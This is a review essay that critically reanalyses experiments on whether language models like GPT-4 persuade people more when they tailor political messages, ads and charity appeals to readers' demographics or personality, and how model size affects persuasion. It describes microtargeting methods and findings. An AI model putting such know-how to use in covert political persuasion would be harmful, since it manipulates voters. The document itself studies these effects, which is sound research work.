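On digital privacy, the tailored messages outperformed the generic one by 1.65 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, it probably did not come from knowing the reader, because messages based on wrong attributes did exactly as well. The messages argued against stronger privacy rights, and the researchers note that a single message raised average support for this position by nearly 50%. That is a relative increase: a rise of 6 to 8 points is nearly half only if support started at around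 15 out of 100, which left a lot of room to rise.

Support for renewable energy was extremely high before participants read any message, and none of the three kinds of message raised it significantly, so this issue cannot show which kind works better. It also has a good deal of influence on the averages in the last row, which give more weight to issues with less statistical noise. Leaving it out would not give tailoring an advantage over the generic message. On the other three issues, the unweighted averages are 7.0 points for accurate targeting, 8.9 for the generic message and 4.4 for false targeting.

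Across all four issues, the generic messages were about twice as persuasive as the falsely targeted ones (P = 0.016). The accurately targeted messages fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either. In their abstract, Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the influence of current models may come from how persuasive their generic messages are, not from their ability to tailor messages. Margetts said in the University of Oxford's *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study* that the finding goes some way towards challenging technology leaders' "grand claims" about microtargeting.

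### How large a benefit the data allow

The article gives a P value for the average difference between accurately targeted and generic messages. A rough confidence interval follows from it, since P = 0.226 corresponds to a difference of about 1.21 standard errors:

difference = 4.83 − 6.20 = −1.37

standard error ≈ 1.37 / 1.21 = 1.13

95% interval ≈ −1.37 ± 1.96 × 1.13, or −3.6 to +0.8

On these four issues, then, tailoring could have reduced the persuasive effect by up to 3.6 percentage points or increased it by up to 0.8, which would make a tailored message about 14% more persuasive than a generic one. To match the 70% advantage that Tappin and colleagues found for targeted advertisements, the tailored messages would have needed an effect of about 10.5 points, far outside the interval. However, GPT-4 had no earlier responses to guide its tailoring.

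Later accounts have sometimes mistaken the null result for a finding of equality. *Tailored Truths* (2025), an experiment on personalized persuasion with fabricated statistics, describes GPT-4 as equally persuasive with and without the personal data. The interval includes equality, but most of it lies on the side where tailoring makes messages less persuasive.

The interval may also be too wide. The P values for the separate issues imply standard errors of 1.1 to 1.4 points, so the average of four independent estimates should have a standard error of about 0.6, not 1.13. Perhaps the researchers compared each kind of message with the control group and then compared the two averages as if they were independent. This would count the small control group's chance error twice, although that error cancels out when tailored and generic messages are compared directly. It would also roughly reproduce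 all three published P values for the averages. Or the researchers may have allowed for real variation between issues. With a standard error of 0.6, the interval would run from about −2.6 to just below zero, so accurate targeting would be slightly but significantly worse than no targeting, and probably significantly better than false targeting. Anyone can check these approximations, which are based on rounded figures, against the public dataset.

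Both intervals apply only to the four issues tested. The difference between tailored and generic messages ranged from +1.65 points on privacy to −4.65 on China, so another four issues might have given a very different average. Treating these four as a random sample of political issues widens the interval to roughly −6 to +3. The experiment is good evidence that tailoring did not help much on these issues, but much weaker evidence about politics in general.

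### Adding more facts

If GPT-4 can use personal facts to persuade, its messages should be more persuasive when it has nine facts about a reader than when it has one. Hackenburg and Margetts estimated that each additional attribute increased the persuasive effect by 0.13 percentage points of the scale on average (P = 0.20). By issue, the estimates were 0.37 points for China, 0.35 for privacy, 0.06 for renewable energy and −0.27 for NATO. None of these estimates was significant, though the one for privacy came close (P = 0.066).

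The estimated effect of 0.13 points is per attribute, so going from one attribute to nine would add about one point, with an interval from roughly −0.5 to +2.6. More information could therefore have helped somewhat. When the researchers compared one attribute with nine directly, without assuming a steady increase, they found no sign of a benefit (P = 0.805).

They had planned to include the generic message in this analysis as a message with zero attributes, but left it out because its prompt was slightly different. This departure from the preregistration makes the result easier to interpret, since the remaining messages all came from the same instructions and differed only in how much information about the reader GPT-4 was given.

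The kind of information used to tailor the messages did not seem to matter either. The researchers compared messages tailored to different attributes and found no significant differences (P = 0.689 across all issues). Even party and ideology worked no better than the rest. The researchers did not test combinations of attributes, so tailoring a message to both age and gender, for example, might work better than tailoring it to either alone.

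The effect of tailoring did not differ significantly by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion, but the tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or older more than they persuaded younger people. One significant result among six comparisons could easily be chance, so the age difference should be tested again before anyone draws conclusions about older voters from it.

### Differences between the prompts

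The researchers gave GPT-4 different instructions in the accurately targeted and generic conditions, although ideally only the facts it received would have differed. The generic prompt described GPT-4 as a "political persuasion expert" who had to convince "a person". The tailored prompts described it as a specialist in microtargeting who was writing for person X and had to keep the tailoring from showing. This last rule might have weakened the tailored messages. When writing for a Catholic nurse, GPT-4 had to use her details without revealing that it had them, and that constraint may produce a message vaguer than a plain argument for sanctions.

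The experiment cannot separate the effect of these instructions from the effect of the facts about each reader. That would have required another condition in which GPT-4 received either the microtargeting instructions without any attributes or general advice about suiting the audience. Comparing accurate with false targeting avoids this problem because the instructions were identical. But accurate targeting could be more persuasive than false targeting either because correct facts help or because wrong ones put readers off. The results for NATO look more like the second, since the falsely targeted messages were much less persuasive than the generic one, while the accurately targeted messages were no more persuasive than it.

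*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) used more similar prompts for its personalized and generic messages. GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, wrote short appeals for cancer charities, and the generic prompt differed only in leaving out the sentence about the audience. In the first of the paper's two studies, with 658 participants, personalized appeals raised no more money than generic ones. However, readers rated the model's appeals as less persuasive when it had written them for someone of the opposite description. This resembles the pattern for NATO, but here the wording of the prompts cannot explain it.

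In Caffier and colleagues' second study, 642 participants gave away an average of 13.7% of a small bonus after personalized appeals and 11.1% after generic ones. But this comparison combines the model's appeals with human ones, and the human writers were tailoring their appeals to people like themselves. GPT-4.5 may account for little of the difference, because its appeals were reused from the first study.

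### One model and one sample

GPT-4, as it was in July 2023, wrote all the tailored messages from a single style of prompt. It was then the best model available to the public. Some researchers reported that it got worse at certain tasks during the experiment, which OpenAI denied. Hackenburg and Margetts could not rule out that the model had changed while they were using it. They expect their result to be a lower bound on what language models can do with personal data. This is a reasonable guess about later models, but the experiment provides no evidence on how quickly the ability might improve.

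The sample was balanced by sex but leaned liberal and Democratic. The researchers note that this could matter because people's existing attitudes probably affect how they respond to persuasion. It could also make the generic messages look more effective, since an argument that happens to suit liberals will do well without tailoring if most readers are liberals. A campaign with a more mixed audience might therefore gain more from tailoring, though the lack of a significant difference between parties is some evidence against this. Dropout is a smaller concern. About 412 people, or 4%, left before answering the questions on the issue, and the researchers calculated that uneven losses between the conditions could not have produced the results.

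Every participant was also shown the message, whereas a campaign can't be sure that people will see its messages. Margetts raised this point in *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?*, an interview about Hackenburg and Margetts (2024). Online, a political message competes with everything else on the screen, and Margetts admitted with some regret that most people prefer shopping to politics. Tailoring might help a message get noticed even if it adds nothing once someone is reading, but the experiment could not have detected that benefit.

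### Why tailoring might not have helped

The researchers offer three explanations. The simplest is that the best case for a policy is much the same for everyone. The strongest argument for sanctions on China, for example, may be about China and not depend on who is reading. If so, tailoring can make a message less persuasive, because in 200 words an argument chosen to suit the reader takes up space that a better general argument could have used.

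Alternatively, GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups, such as older Black Democrats, think, and so chosen the wrong arguments for them. The researchers cite an evaluation of nine language models, six of them from OpenAI, in which none accurately reproduced the opinions of 22 American demographic groups, even when asked to answer as a member of the group.

The third explanation is that GPT-4's picture of a group may be right on average but miss the differences within it. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Earlier research suggests that this can push a model towards the most common view within a group and away from less common ones. GPT-4 might then write to every Democrat as if they were the typical Democrat, and readers who aren't typical may find the message stereotyped or off-putting.

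These explanations have different implications for future models. If the best argument is the same for everyone, better models will gain little from personal data. If GPT-4's assumptions about the groups were wrong, a model with more accurate assumptions should do better with the same ten attributes. If GPT-4 treated people only as members of their groups, better tailoring would require information about each person that demographic labels don't contain.

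The results do not show which explanation is correct, but they limit the first. If personal attributes were irrelevant to which arguments work, false targeting should have done as well as accurate targeting. It did on privacy, but on NATO it did nearly five points worse. So the attributes mattered on at least one issue, and the explanation may differ by issue.

### The exchange with Teeny and Matz

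In October 2024, PNAS published a letter from Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz about the experiment, together with a reply from Hackenburg and Margetts. Teeny and Matz, who study personalized persuasion, had worked on the experiments in which Matz and colleagues found an advantage for messages matched to psychological profiles. They offered two reasons for the null result.

Their first reason was that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough, which they illustrated with a plot. The researchers agreed and pointed to similar evidence in their own article. After giving their opinions, participants had said what sort of person would find the message persuasive, on a scale from someone very different from themselves to someone very similar. The share of participants who answered "somewhat similar" was 4.3 percentage points higher with accurate targeting than with the generic message. The share who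 answered "very different" was 2.8 points higher with false targeting than with accurate targeting. Both differences are small but statistically significant. Most participants thought the message they had read would persuade both people like them and people unlike them.

This is reasonable evidence that the tailoring was weak, but it isn't decisive, because GPT-4 was told to hide it. A message could be based entirely on the reader's age and religion and still look like an ordinary argument. Participants who read accurately targeted messages were 3 percentage points more likely than readers of the generic message to think an AI had written what they read (P = 0.012), so tailoring may have made the writing seem slightly less human.

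In their second objection, Teeny and Matz contrasted the "simple sociodemographics" in the experiment with the "rich psychological characteristics" in their own research, and said a null result was to be expected. The researchers who ran the experiment called this puzzling. They replied that decades of political science show that party, race, age and gender strongly influence people's political attitudes, how they vote and how receptive they are to messages. Campaigns also have and use this kind of information, while psychological traits are much harder for them to get.

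The first half of this reply has a weakness. Tailoring depends on predicting which of two arguments would persuade someone more, and party may not predict that even if it predicts their opinion of a policy almost perfectly. The point about campaigns is stronger. Even if tailoring by age and party was never likely to work, as Teeny and Matz suggest, confirming this is useful because age and party are the information most campaigns have. In the June interview, Hackenburg and Margetts also mentioned voting and donation records, along with estimates of personality and browsing histories that consultancies and technology companies can supply.

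Chatbots may make such information easier to obtain. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, point out that a model can ask its users questions and adapt to the answers. Teeny makes a similar point in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), saying that people's chat histories can reveal their private thoughts. According to the article, demographic information may be too broad to be very useful, and psychological information is more promising. But the article includes political ideology in psychological information, and ideology was one of the ten attributes that GPT-4 received in the PNAS experiment, where ideology worked no better than the others.

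Hackenburg seems to have become more open to the value of richer data between June and October. In the June interview, Hackenburg thought that more intimate traits were unlikely to bring significant returns if basic ones brought none, but called for more research. In the October reply to Teeny and Matz, Hackenburg acknowledged that effective microtargeting might need richer data and more complex methods than many people had expected.

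The researchers ended their reply by defending their measure of persuasion, writing that, unlike several of the studies Teeny and Matz cited, theirs had measured attitude change directly in a large randomized experiment. Other researchers often ask people how persuasive they find a message, but Jones and Bergen report that such ratings are only fairly weakly related to how far messages change minds. In the PNAS experiment, for example, readers were slightly more inclined to see tailored messages as persuasive to people like themselves, but on China and NATO the tailored messages persuaded them less than the generic ones.

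## Other tests of tailoring, and why the results differ

In other experiments on tailoring, researchers who measured people's opinions have mostly found no clear gain, while most of those who report a gain asked people to rate the messages. The two groups also differ in the personal data they used, the size of their experiments, and what they compared the tailored message with, so the choice of measure is only one possible reason for the disagreement.

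### Customization and elaboration

In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues, of Brigham Young University, ran two online studies with GPT-4, which they published in PNAS a year later. One was about immigration (1,862 participants) and the other was about whether teachers should bring their own social and political views into the classroom (1,819 participants). The studies tested two theories of what makes a message persuasive.

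According to the theory of customization, an argument works better when it suits the listener's characteristics, values or beliefs. Elaboration is the mental effort someone puts into a message. In the elaboration likelihood model, an established theory in psychology, people who think hard about a strong argument change their minds more, and for longer, than people who give it little thought and rely on superficial cues. Thinking hard can also make persuasion less effective, because people who dislike a conclusion may look for objections to it.

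These theories are difficult to test with human persuaders, who change a good deal else about an exchange when they customize a message or turn it into a conversation. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 do all the persuading, inside the same survey:

| Condition | Format | Personal data given to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic message | Single message | No |
| Microtargeted message | Single message | Yes |
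| Direct persuasion | Six-turn conversation | Yes |
| Motivational interview | Six-turn conversation | Yes |
| Two control conditions | Message or six-turn conversation about board games | No |

GPT-4 argued against whatever view the participant had expressed at the start, so even the generic message depended on one fact about its reader. In the other three treatments, GPT-4 also received the participant's age, gender, race, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, location, party and ideology, and had instructions not to mention these details. Counsellors use motivational interviews to get people to voice their own doubts. In this experiment's version, the researchers told GPT-4 not to introduce new arguments, hoping that people would have less to resist.

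Participants answered the same three policy questions before and after the treatment. Argyle and colleagues predicted that the generic message would change opinions least, the microtargeted message more, direct persuasion more still, and the motivational interview most. The results did not follow this order. The treatments moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 percent of the scale, with no clear difference between the generic message, the microtargeted message and direct persuasion. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and its effect on immigration opinions was not significant. Participants also became more willing to vote for a candidate who shared the message's position, by similar amounts.

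The researchers designed the study to detect differences of 2 percentage points between treatments, and a calculation afterward put the smallest detectable difference nearer 1.5. That is precise for this kind of research, but large compared with the effects themselves. If a generic message moves opinion by 3 points, a tailored one would have to move it by about 5 for the researchers to detect the difference reliably. They can therefore rule out the 70% advantage that Tappin and colleagues found for targeted advertisements more confidently than an advantage of 20% or 30%, which a campaign might still want.

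GPT-4 may also have tailored its messages less than the theory requires. To check that the conditions differed only in approach, Argyle and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-4o, summarize the main argument of each text in one sentence, then mapped how similar the summaries were. When the full texts were mapped, generic and microtargeted messages formed separate clusters, but their summaries overlapped heavily. The researchers consider this a strength because no treatment had better arguments than the others. It also suggests that GPT-4 mostly gave different people the same argument in different words. If tailoring works by finding the argument that matters to a particular person, this experiment may hardly have tested it, although one-sentence summaries may hide some of the differences.

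### What the conversations can and cannot show

GPT-4 had personal data in both kinds of conversation, so comparing either with the generic message combines the effects of conversation and personal data. Comparing direct persuasion with the microtargeted message is fairer because GPT-4 had the same data for both, although it received a list of persuasive tactics only for the conversation. The similar results suggest that six turns of argument added little, at least in the minutes after the conversation. The researchers did not survey people again later, so they could not test whether thinking harder makes a change of opinion last longer, as the theory predicts.

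Argyle and colleagues also could not measure what personal data contributed to a conversation, because GPT-4 had such data in every conversation. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) compares chatbots with and without personalization. The estimated change in people's opinions was 0.179 with a personalized chatbot, which was not significant (P = 0.34), and 0.122 with a standard one. The gap of 0.057 is less than a third of the standard error of the personalized estimate, so the results are just as consistent with no benefit from personalization, although the paper describes it as clearly amplifying the shift.

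In the immigration study by Argyle and colleagues, about a quarter of participants started out neutral. Because of a programming error, GPT-4 argued for more immigration with all of them, when it should have argued for less with some. The researchers report that this did not affect their results, which is plausible because the error applied to every treatment alike. But the study has no evidence on how neutral people respond to the case for restricting immigration. The researchers fixed the error for the study on schools.

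The researchers also asked whether participants saw people on the other side as reasonable and worthy of respect. On immigration, participants moved towards their opponents' position without coming to respect them more. Respect rose significantly only after the two kinds of conversation about schools, perhaps because GPT-4 often used tolerance of diversity as an argument in them. In an earlier experiment by the same team, by contrast, a language model that helped people discuss politics more politely increased their respect for each other without changing their positions.

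### Messages matched to personality

Most of the experiments by Matz and colleagues relied on the Big Five, the traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the first experiment, GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for people at opposite ends of a trait, such as one for enthusiastic extraverts and one for reserved, quiet people. The 120 participants marked on an 11-point scale which advertisement in each pair was more effective. The more extraverted they were, the more they favoured the advertisement for extraverts. The same pattern held for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness.

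Matz and colleagues then tested advertisements for trainers, messages about exercise and political speeches about climate change. Participants rated the messages, divided 100 points among five speeches, or said how much they would pay for a phone or give to a politician, without spending any money. None of these tests measured whether an opinion had changed.

The paper's abstract describes personalized messages as more influential than "non-personalized" ones. In all but the last study, however, the alternative was a message written for a different kind of person. In the last study, 297 people whose personality scores the researchers already had saw both a generic advertisement and one that ChatGPT had written for their most distinctive trait. One pair advertised a weekend in Rome and another Nike trainers. When only the first Rome advertisement each person saw was counted, the personalized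 ones scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale, or about 7% of the scale's range. People who saw them also said they would spend $117 more on the trip. For the trainers, neither difference was significant.

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* applied the idea to politics, using openness alone. In each of its four studies, British participants rated how persuasive they found ten political advertisements, from 1 to 5. Another language model had scored each advertisement for how much it should appeal to open people, and the researchers calculated the mismatch between person and advertisement in standard deviations:

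mismatch = |*z*(person's openness) − *z*(advertisement's openness)|

With real Facebook advertisements, ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 points for each additional standard deviation of mismatch. The researchers then had language models rewrite advertisements in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. The effect was 0.01 points with GPT-3, just short of significance, and 0.03 points with ChatGPT, less than 1% of the scale. These smaller figures may be the better guide to tailoring, because both versions of a rewritten advertisement make the same case. Real advertisements differ in subject as well as style, so part of their effect may come from open people liking certain causes.

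The researchers call these effects small but argue that they add up across a large audience. In a simulation, matching messages to readers' personalities persuaded 2,490 more people in every 100,000. The simulation counts people as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement rises above the middle of the scale. A committed supporter might give such a rating without having changed their mind, so the figure is not a number of votes.

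### Warning people about targeted advertisements

Some of the same researchers then tested whether a warning helps people resist advertisements matched to their personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 666, 432 and 669 participants. Each participant rated five advertisements that did not suit their level of openness and ten that did. Before five of the ten, a popup warned that the advertisement seemed to target their personality. The researchers selected real advertisements from Facebook, so the experiments measured how well matching advertisements to people works, not how well a language model tailors them.

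Without a warning, people rated the matching advertisements 0.15 to 0.22 points higher on a five-point scale, or about 4 to 5 percentage points. The researchers recruited only people from the top and bottom 30% for openness, so the difference is probably larger than it would be in the general public. On average, participants rated even the matching advertisements slightly below the middle of the scale.

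The popup lowered ratings by 0.03 points in the first two experiments and by 0.06 in the third, where the difference was just significant. Carrella and colleagues conclude that warnings have no practical effect, because all three estimates fell within ±0.126 points, a range they treated as equivalent to zero. By that standard, a warning that lowered ratings by 0.12 points would count as having no effect, even though it would remove more than half of the advantage of matching in every experiment. In the third experiment, the popup's estimated effect was over a third of that advantage. The results support the title's claim that warnings did not eliminate the advantage, but they are also consistent with a modest reduction.

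### Tailoring that displaces the argument

Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, examined why matching works in some experiments but not others. They had GPT-4 write Chinese advertisements for smartwatches and flu vaccination, in versions for people high and low in openness or conscientiousness. As in the first studies by Matz and colleagues, participants compared the two versions in each pair, so the results show how people rated the messages, not whether their opinions changed.

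In the first experiment, with 189 people, only one of the four combinations of topic and trait produced a matching effect. Conscientious people preferred the conscientious version of the vaccine message. Xu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's texts sometimes included too little about the product itself. The smartwatch advertisement for open people called the watch a "timepiece of art" and said little about tracking health or paying for things, the main reasons to buy one.

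Xu and colleagues then told GPT-4 which features every version had to mention. In a second experiment with 219 people, matching effects appeared in nearly every comparison. A third, with 210 people and five new topics, found them in 16 of 18 comparisons. These results support one explanation Hackenburg and Margetts offered for their own result, that a tailored argument can take the place of a better general one. The support would be stronger if Xu and colleagues had randomly assigned people to messages with or without the required features instead of comparing separate samples. The only matching effect in the first experiment was 0.64 to 0.72 standard deviations, but it was no more than 0.45 in the second, so listing the features did not increase every matching effect.

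Their participants tended to prefer the style that suited the topic, such as an extraverted advertisement for a music festival, regardless of personality. This shared preference was 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations from neutral. People high and low in a trait differed by at most 0.68 in that experiment, which would put each group about 0.34 from the average. By this rough calculation, introverts also preferred the extraverted festival advertisement, but less strongly than extraverts did. Although the matching effect is real, an organizer who wanted to sell tickets should still show everyone the extraverted advertisement.

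### The estimates side by side

Points in the following table are percentage points of the answer scale or, for donations, of the bonus that participants could give away. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The estimates cannot be averaged, because a point of opinion and a point on a rating scale measure different things.

| Experiment | Tailored to | Measure | Compared with | Estimated gain |
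|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues (debate) | Demographics and politics | Opinion | GPT-4 without the data | 49% higher odds (−3% to +128%) |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | Opinion | Generic message | −1.4 points (roughly −3.6 to +0.8) |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | Opinion | Message for someone else | +1.7 points, not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics and politics | Opinion | Generic message | No significant difference; power to detect 2 points |
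| *Beyond One-Way Influence* (conversation) | Individual user | Opinion | Standard chatbot | 0.06 in the paper's units, well within chance |
| Tappin and colleagues (chosen advertisements) | One trait, such as party | Opinion | Best single advertisement | Up to 70% more persuasive |
| Caffier and colleagues | Demographics, politics, religiosity | Donations | Generic appeal | Not significant in Study 1; +2.6 points in Study 2 |
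| Matz and colleagues, last study | One personality trait | Rating | Generic advertisement | +7 points (Rome); +3, not significant (trainers) |
| *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (ChatGPT) | Openness | Rating | Closer against poorer match | Under 1 point per standard deviation |
| Carrella and colleagues (chosen advertisements) | Openness | Rating | Mismatched advertisements | +4 to +5 points |
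| Xu and colleagues, third study | One personality trait | Rating | Version for the opposite trait | Mostly 0.27 to 0.68 standard deviations |

### Sample size and conversation

Small samples probably exaggerate some of the gains. When Matz and colleagues repeated their iPhone experiment with 471 people instead of 120, the standardized effect of matching fell from 0.40 to 0.29 for extraversion, from 0.29 to 0.20 for conscientiousness, and from 0.36 to 0.16 for openness. But chance cannot explain all of the gains, because 20 of the 33 effects they tested were significant, and only one or two would be expected if matching never worked.

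A study's ability to detect small effects depends on the number of ratings as well as the number of people. In the ChatGPT study of openness, about 800 participants each rated ten advertisements on six questions, for a total of about 48,000 answers. This was enough for an effect of less than 1 point to be significant. Argyle and colleagues would probably have missed a gain of that size in opinion, so some of the positive and null results may not conflict. This difference in sensitivity cannot explain the larger gains, such as the 7 points for Rome.

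Whether a test used a conversation or a single message does not explain the pattern either. The personality experiments found gains with single messages, while the evidence for gains in conversations is weak. The debate experiment's estimate is large but not statistically significant. *Beyond One-Way Influence* found no clear gain, and a much larger British study of conversations found only a small one. Pooling earlier studies would not have answered the question, because *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies in its review explicitly used personalization.

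### Psychological data and ratings

Most of the clear gains in the table come from tailoring to personality, but nearly all the personality experiments also used ratings as their measure. The table therefore can't show whether the gains came from the psychological data that Teeny and Matz prefer or from the use of ratings.

Political ideology is useful for comparison because researchers on both sides of the disagreement about tailoring tested it. In one study of 196 people by Matz and colleagues, liberals and conservatives gave higher ratings to climate speeches that appealed to values usually associated with their own side. Hackenburg and Margetts found ideology no more useful than the other attributes in their experiment, while Tappin and colleagues used party and obtained a large gain in actual opinion change. So demographic and political data can help a persuader, at least one who has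 already tested which messages work on whom, but tailoring that improves a message's ratings may not make it more persuasive.

The amount of data the persuader has seems to matter less than how well it can use them. Matz and colleagues planned to tailor each advertisement to several traits at once, but gave up because ChatGPT addressed the traits one after another, with a sentence for openness and then one for extraversion.

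Ratings are a convenient measure, and *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* supports their use by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings of persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. But as Carrella and colleagues explain, critics object that a correlation across people does not establish one across messages. If people who rate advertisements generously are also easier to persuade, ratings would predict whose opinions change, but the advertisement with the highest average rating might not be the one that changes the most opinions. Carrella and colleagues reply with a study of advertisements against vaping, in which the ones people had rated as more persuasive also left them, much later, less inclined to vape.

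Other evidence suggests that ratings overstate what tailoring achieves. When Matz and colleagues had 320 people judge one message per topic, they rated tailored messages higher, with standardized effects of about 0.25. The effects on how much they would pay or donate were 0.04 and 0.08, and neither was significant. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's style changed how much people trusted it without consistently changing what they gave to charity, so it treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes.

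Ratings do not always overstate the effect of tailoring on behaviour. In the second study by Caffier and colleagues, readers gave GPT-4.5's personalized and generic appeals almost identical ratings, although personalized appeals as a whole, including those by human writers, raised more money than generic ones.

### What the tailored message has to beat

The same study contains the clearest evidence that the comparison message matters. Readers rated GPT-4.5's appeals on a seven-point scale:

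| GPT-4.5's appeal | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Written for people like the reader | 4.93 |
| Generic | 4.94 |
| Written for the opposite kind of person | 4.55 |

Personalized appeals scored 0.38 points higher than mismatched appeals, or about 6 percentage points of the scale, but no higher than generic ones. Both comparisons used the same people, measure, model and personal data. If Caffier and colleagues had left out the generic appeals, as most of the personality experiments did, they would have concluded from these ratings that GPT-4.5's personalization worked.

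The choice of comparison matters just as much when researchers measure opinions. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, accurately targeted NATO messages did better than mismatched ones, but the generic message did better still. If they had compared the targeted messages only with the mismatched ones, the result might have been published as evidence for tailoring.

For a campaign, the generic message is the more relevant comparison, because a campaign that lacks data on a voter is unlikely to send one written for the voter's opposite. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine from most of their studies whether matching made messages more persuasive or mismatching made them less persuasive.

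The personalized Rome advertisements are the main exception, because they beat a generic one. The generic one may have been easy to beat, since its prompt only asked ChatGPT to "write a short ad", whereas Hackenburg and Margetts, and Argyle and colleagues, told GPT-4 to act as an expert in persuasion when it wrote their generic messages. In the printed examples, the generic advertisement is also shorter, at about 70 words, while the three personalized ones have between about 95 and 120. Four examples are too few to generalize from, but some of the gain could have come from fuller descriptions of the trip. A test with a generic advertisement of the same length and detail would show how much.

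Mistakes about the comparison group can also affect the design of new experiments. The 81.2% from Salvi and colleagues is personalized GPT-4's advantage over human debaters, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) gives it as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and cites a consensus that personalization is decisive. The new experiment relied on this reading and had every language model write personalized texts. Only the control group read a neutral text, so the experiment cannot show whether personalization helped.

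## How model size, training and instructions change persuasion

In most of the experiments that measured opinions, giving a language model facts about the reader made it little or no more persuasive. A campaign that wants a more persuasive model could instead use a larger one, train it on examples of successful persuasion or write it better instructions. Two research projects with overlapping teams tested these options. The first, published in PNAS in March 2025, used single messages and focused on model size. The second, published in *Science* that December, used conversations and also varied training, instructions and personalization. Effects are again in percentage points of the opinion scale ("points").

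### Separating size from training

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the adjustable values it learns in training. Larger models do better at many tasks, and some industry leaders had warned that they would also be more persuasive. Comparing commercial products isn't a proper test of this, because developers also differ in their post-training, which shapes how a model responds after it has learned from text.

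Hackenburg and colleagues therefore started with versions of 22 open models, which anyone can download and retrain, that had no post-training. The models had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters and came from five families, including Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. The researchers gave each model the same post-training, using 10,000 examples of instructions with suitable answers. In a pilot with 2,325 participants, they had tried three different sets of examples on a Llama 2 model, and none of the resulting versions differed significantly in persuasiveness from the version post-trained by its developer, Meta. They also included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the best commercial models of the time, which they could not retrain.

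Each of the 24 models wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college, making 720 messages in total. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults gave their opinion on one of the positions. Three-quarters of them first read a message written by a model, 5% first read a human-written message that had proved persuasive in an earlier study, and 20% read nothing.

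### How much a larger model gains

On average, a model's message moved opinion by 5.77 points. The researchers related this effect to size with a logarithmic curve:

effect = constant + 1.26 × ln(number of parameters)

The 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.65 to 1.87. On this curve, doubling the number of parameters adds 0.87 points (1.26 × ln 2) and multiplying it by ten adds 2.9. Returns diminish because going from 100 billion parameters to 1 trillion adds only as much as going from 1 billion to 10 billion, although it takes a hundred times as many extra parameters.

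In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (June 2024), an early version of the article, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues inferred that the persuasiveness of single messages would soon reach a ceiling. But a logarithmic curve has no ceiling. It adds 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in model size, which could decide a close election. For the published version, the researchers tried four other curves, and a log-logistic curve, which levels off, fit best. It implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion only 1.25 points more persuasive. Under a power law, another of the curves they tried, the gain might be as much as 5 points.

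The data do not separate these curves well. When the researchers predicted each model's result from the others, the average error was 1.40 points with the log-logistic curve, 1.47 with the logarithmic one and 1.51 with the power law. The log-logistic curve does clearly better than the logarithmic one on one standard measure of fit, but the two score almost the same on another that penalizes complicated curves more heavily. The comparison was not preregistered. The published title replaces "log scaling law" with "diminishing returns", which fits either curve. The abstract's claim that larger models "will not much increase" the persuasiveness of single messages became "may not much increase".

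The evidence is thinnest for the largest models. Only GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were above 72 billion parameters. Their sizes are secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion for each, although unconfirmed reports put GPT-4 at around 1.7 trillion. They thought the developers' post-training was unlikely to have made these two models less persuasive, because both readily wrote what they were asked to. The later *Science* experiments gave more reason to worry about post-training, because two versions of one commercial model differed in persuasiveness by more than 3 points. A difference that large could make the curve relating model size to persuasion look flatter or steeper than it is.

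The article also reports that Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than a Qwen model with only 7 billion parameters. Judging by the assignment probabilities, about 350 people read the Qwen model's messages and about 2,400 read Claude's, so this comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Coherence as an explanation

To find out why larger models did better, the researchers scored each message from 0 to 3, giving one point each for being legible, keeping to the topic and arguing for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less had no persuasive effect, and persuasiveness rose steeply between average scores of 2.5 and 3. Length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral and emotional language did not significantly predict a model's effect. Model size was no longer a significant predictor once the researchers adjusted for the score.

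Larger models may therefore have been more persuasive mainly because they more reliably produced a coherent message on the right side of the issue. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores, so even larger models could not become more persuasive in this way. But the researchers did not randomize coherence, which may have improved along with something they didn't measure, such as the choice of arguments. The score also can't show how much room a good model has to improve, because a dull but competent paragraph gets the same perfect 3 points as a brilliant one.

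### Nineteen models in conversation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three studies run from December 2024 to May 2025. British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models, which ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3. Conversations could last two to ten turns and averaged seven turns over nine minutes. Participants gave their opinion before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The often-quoted total of 76,977 participants includes repeat participation by some of the 42,357 people who took part.

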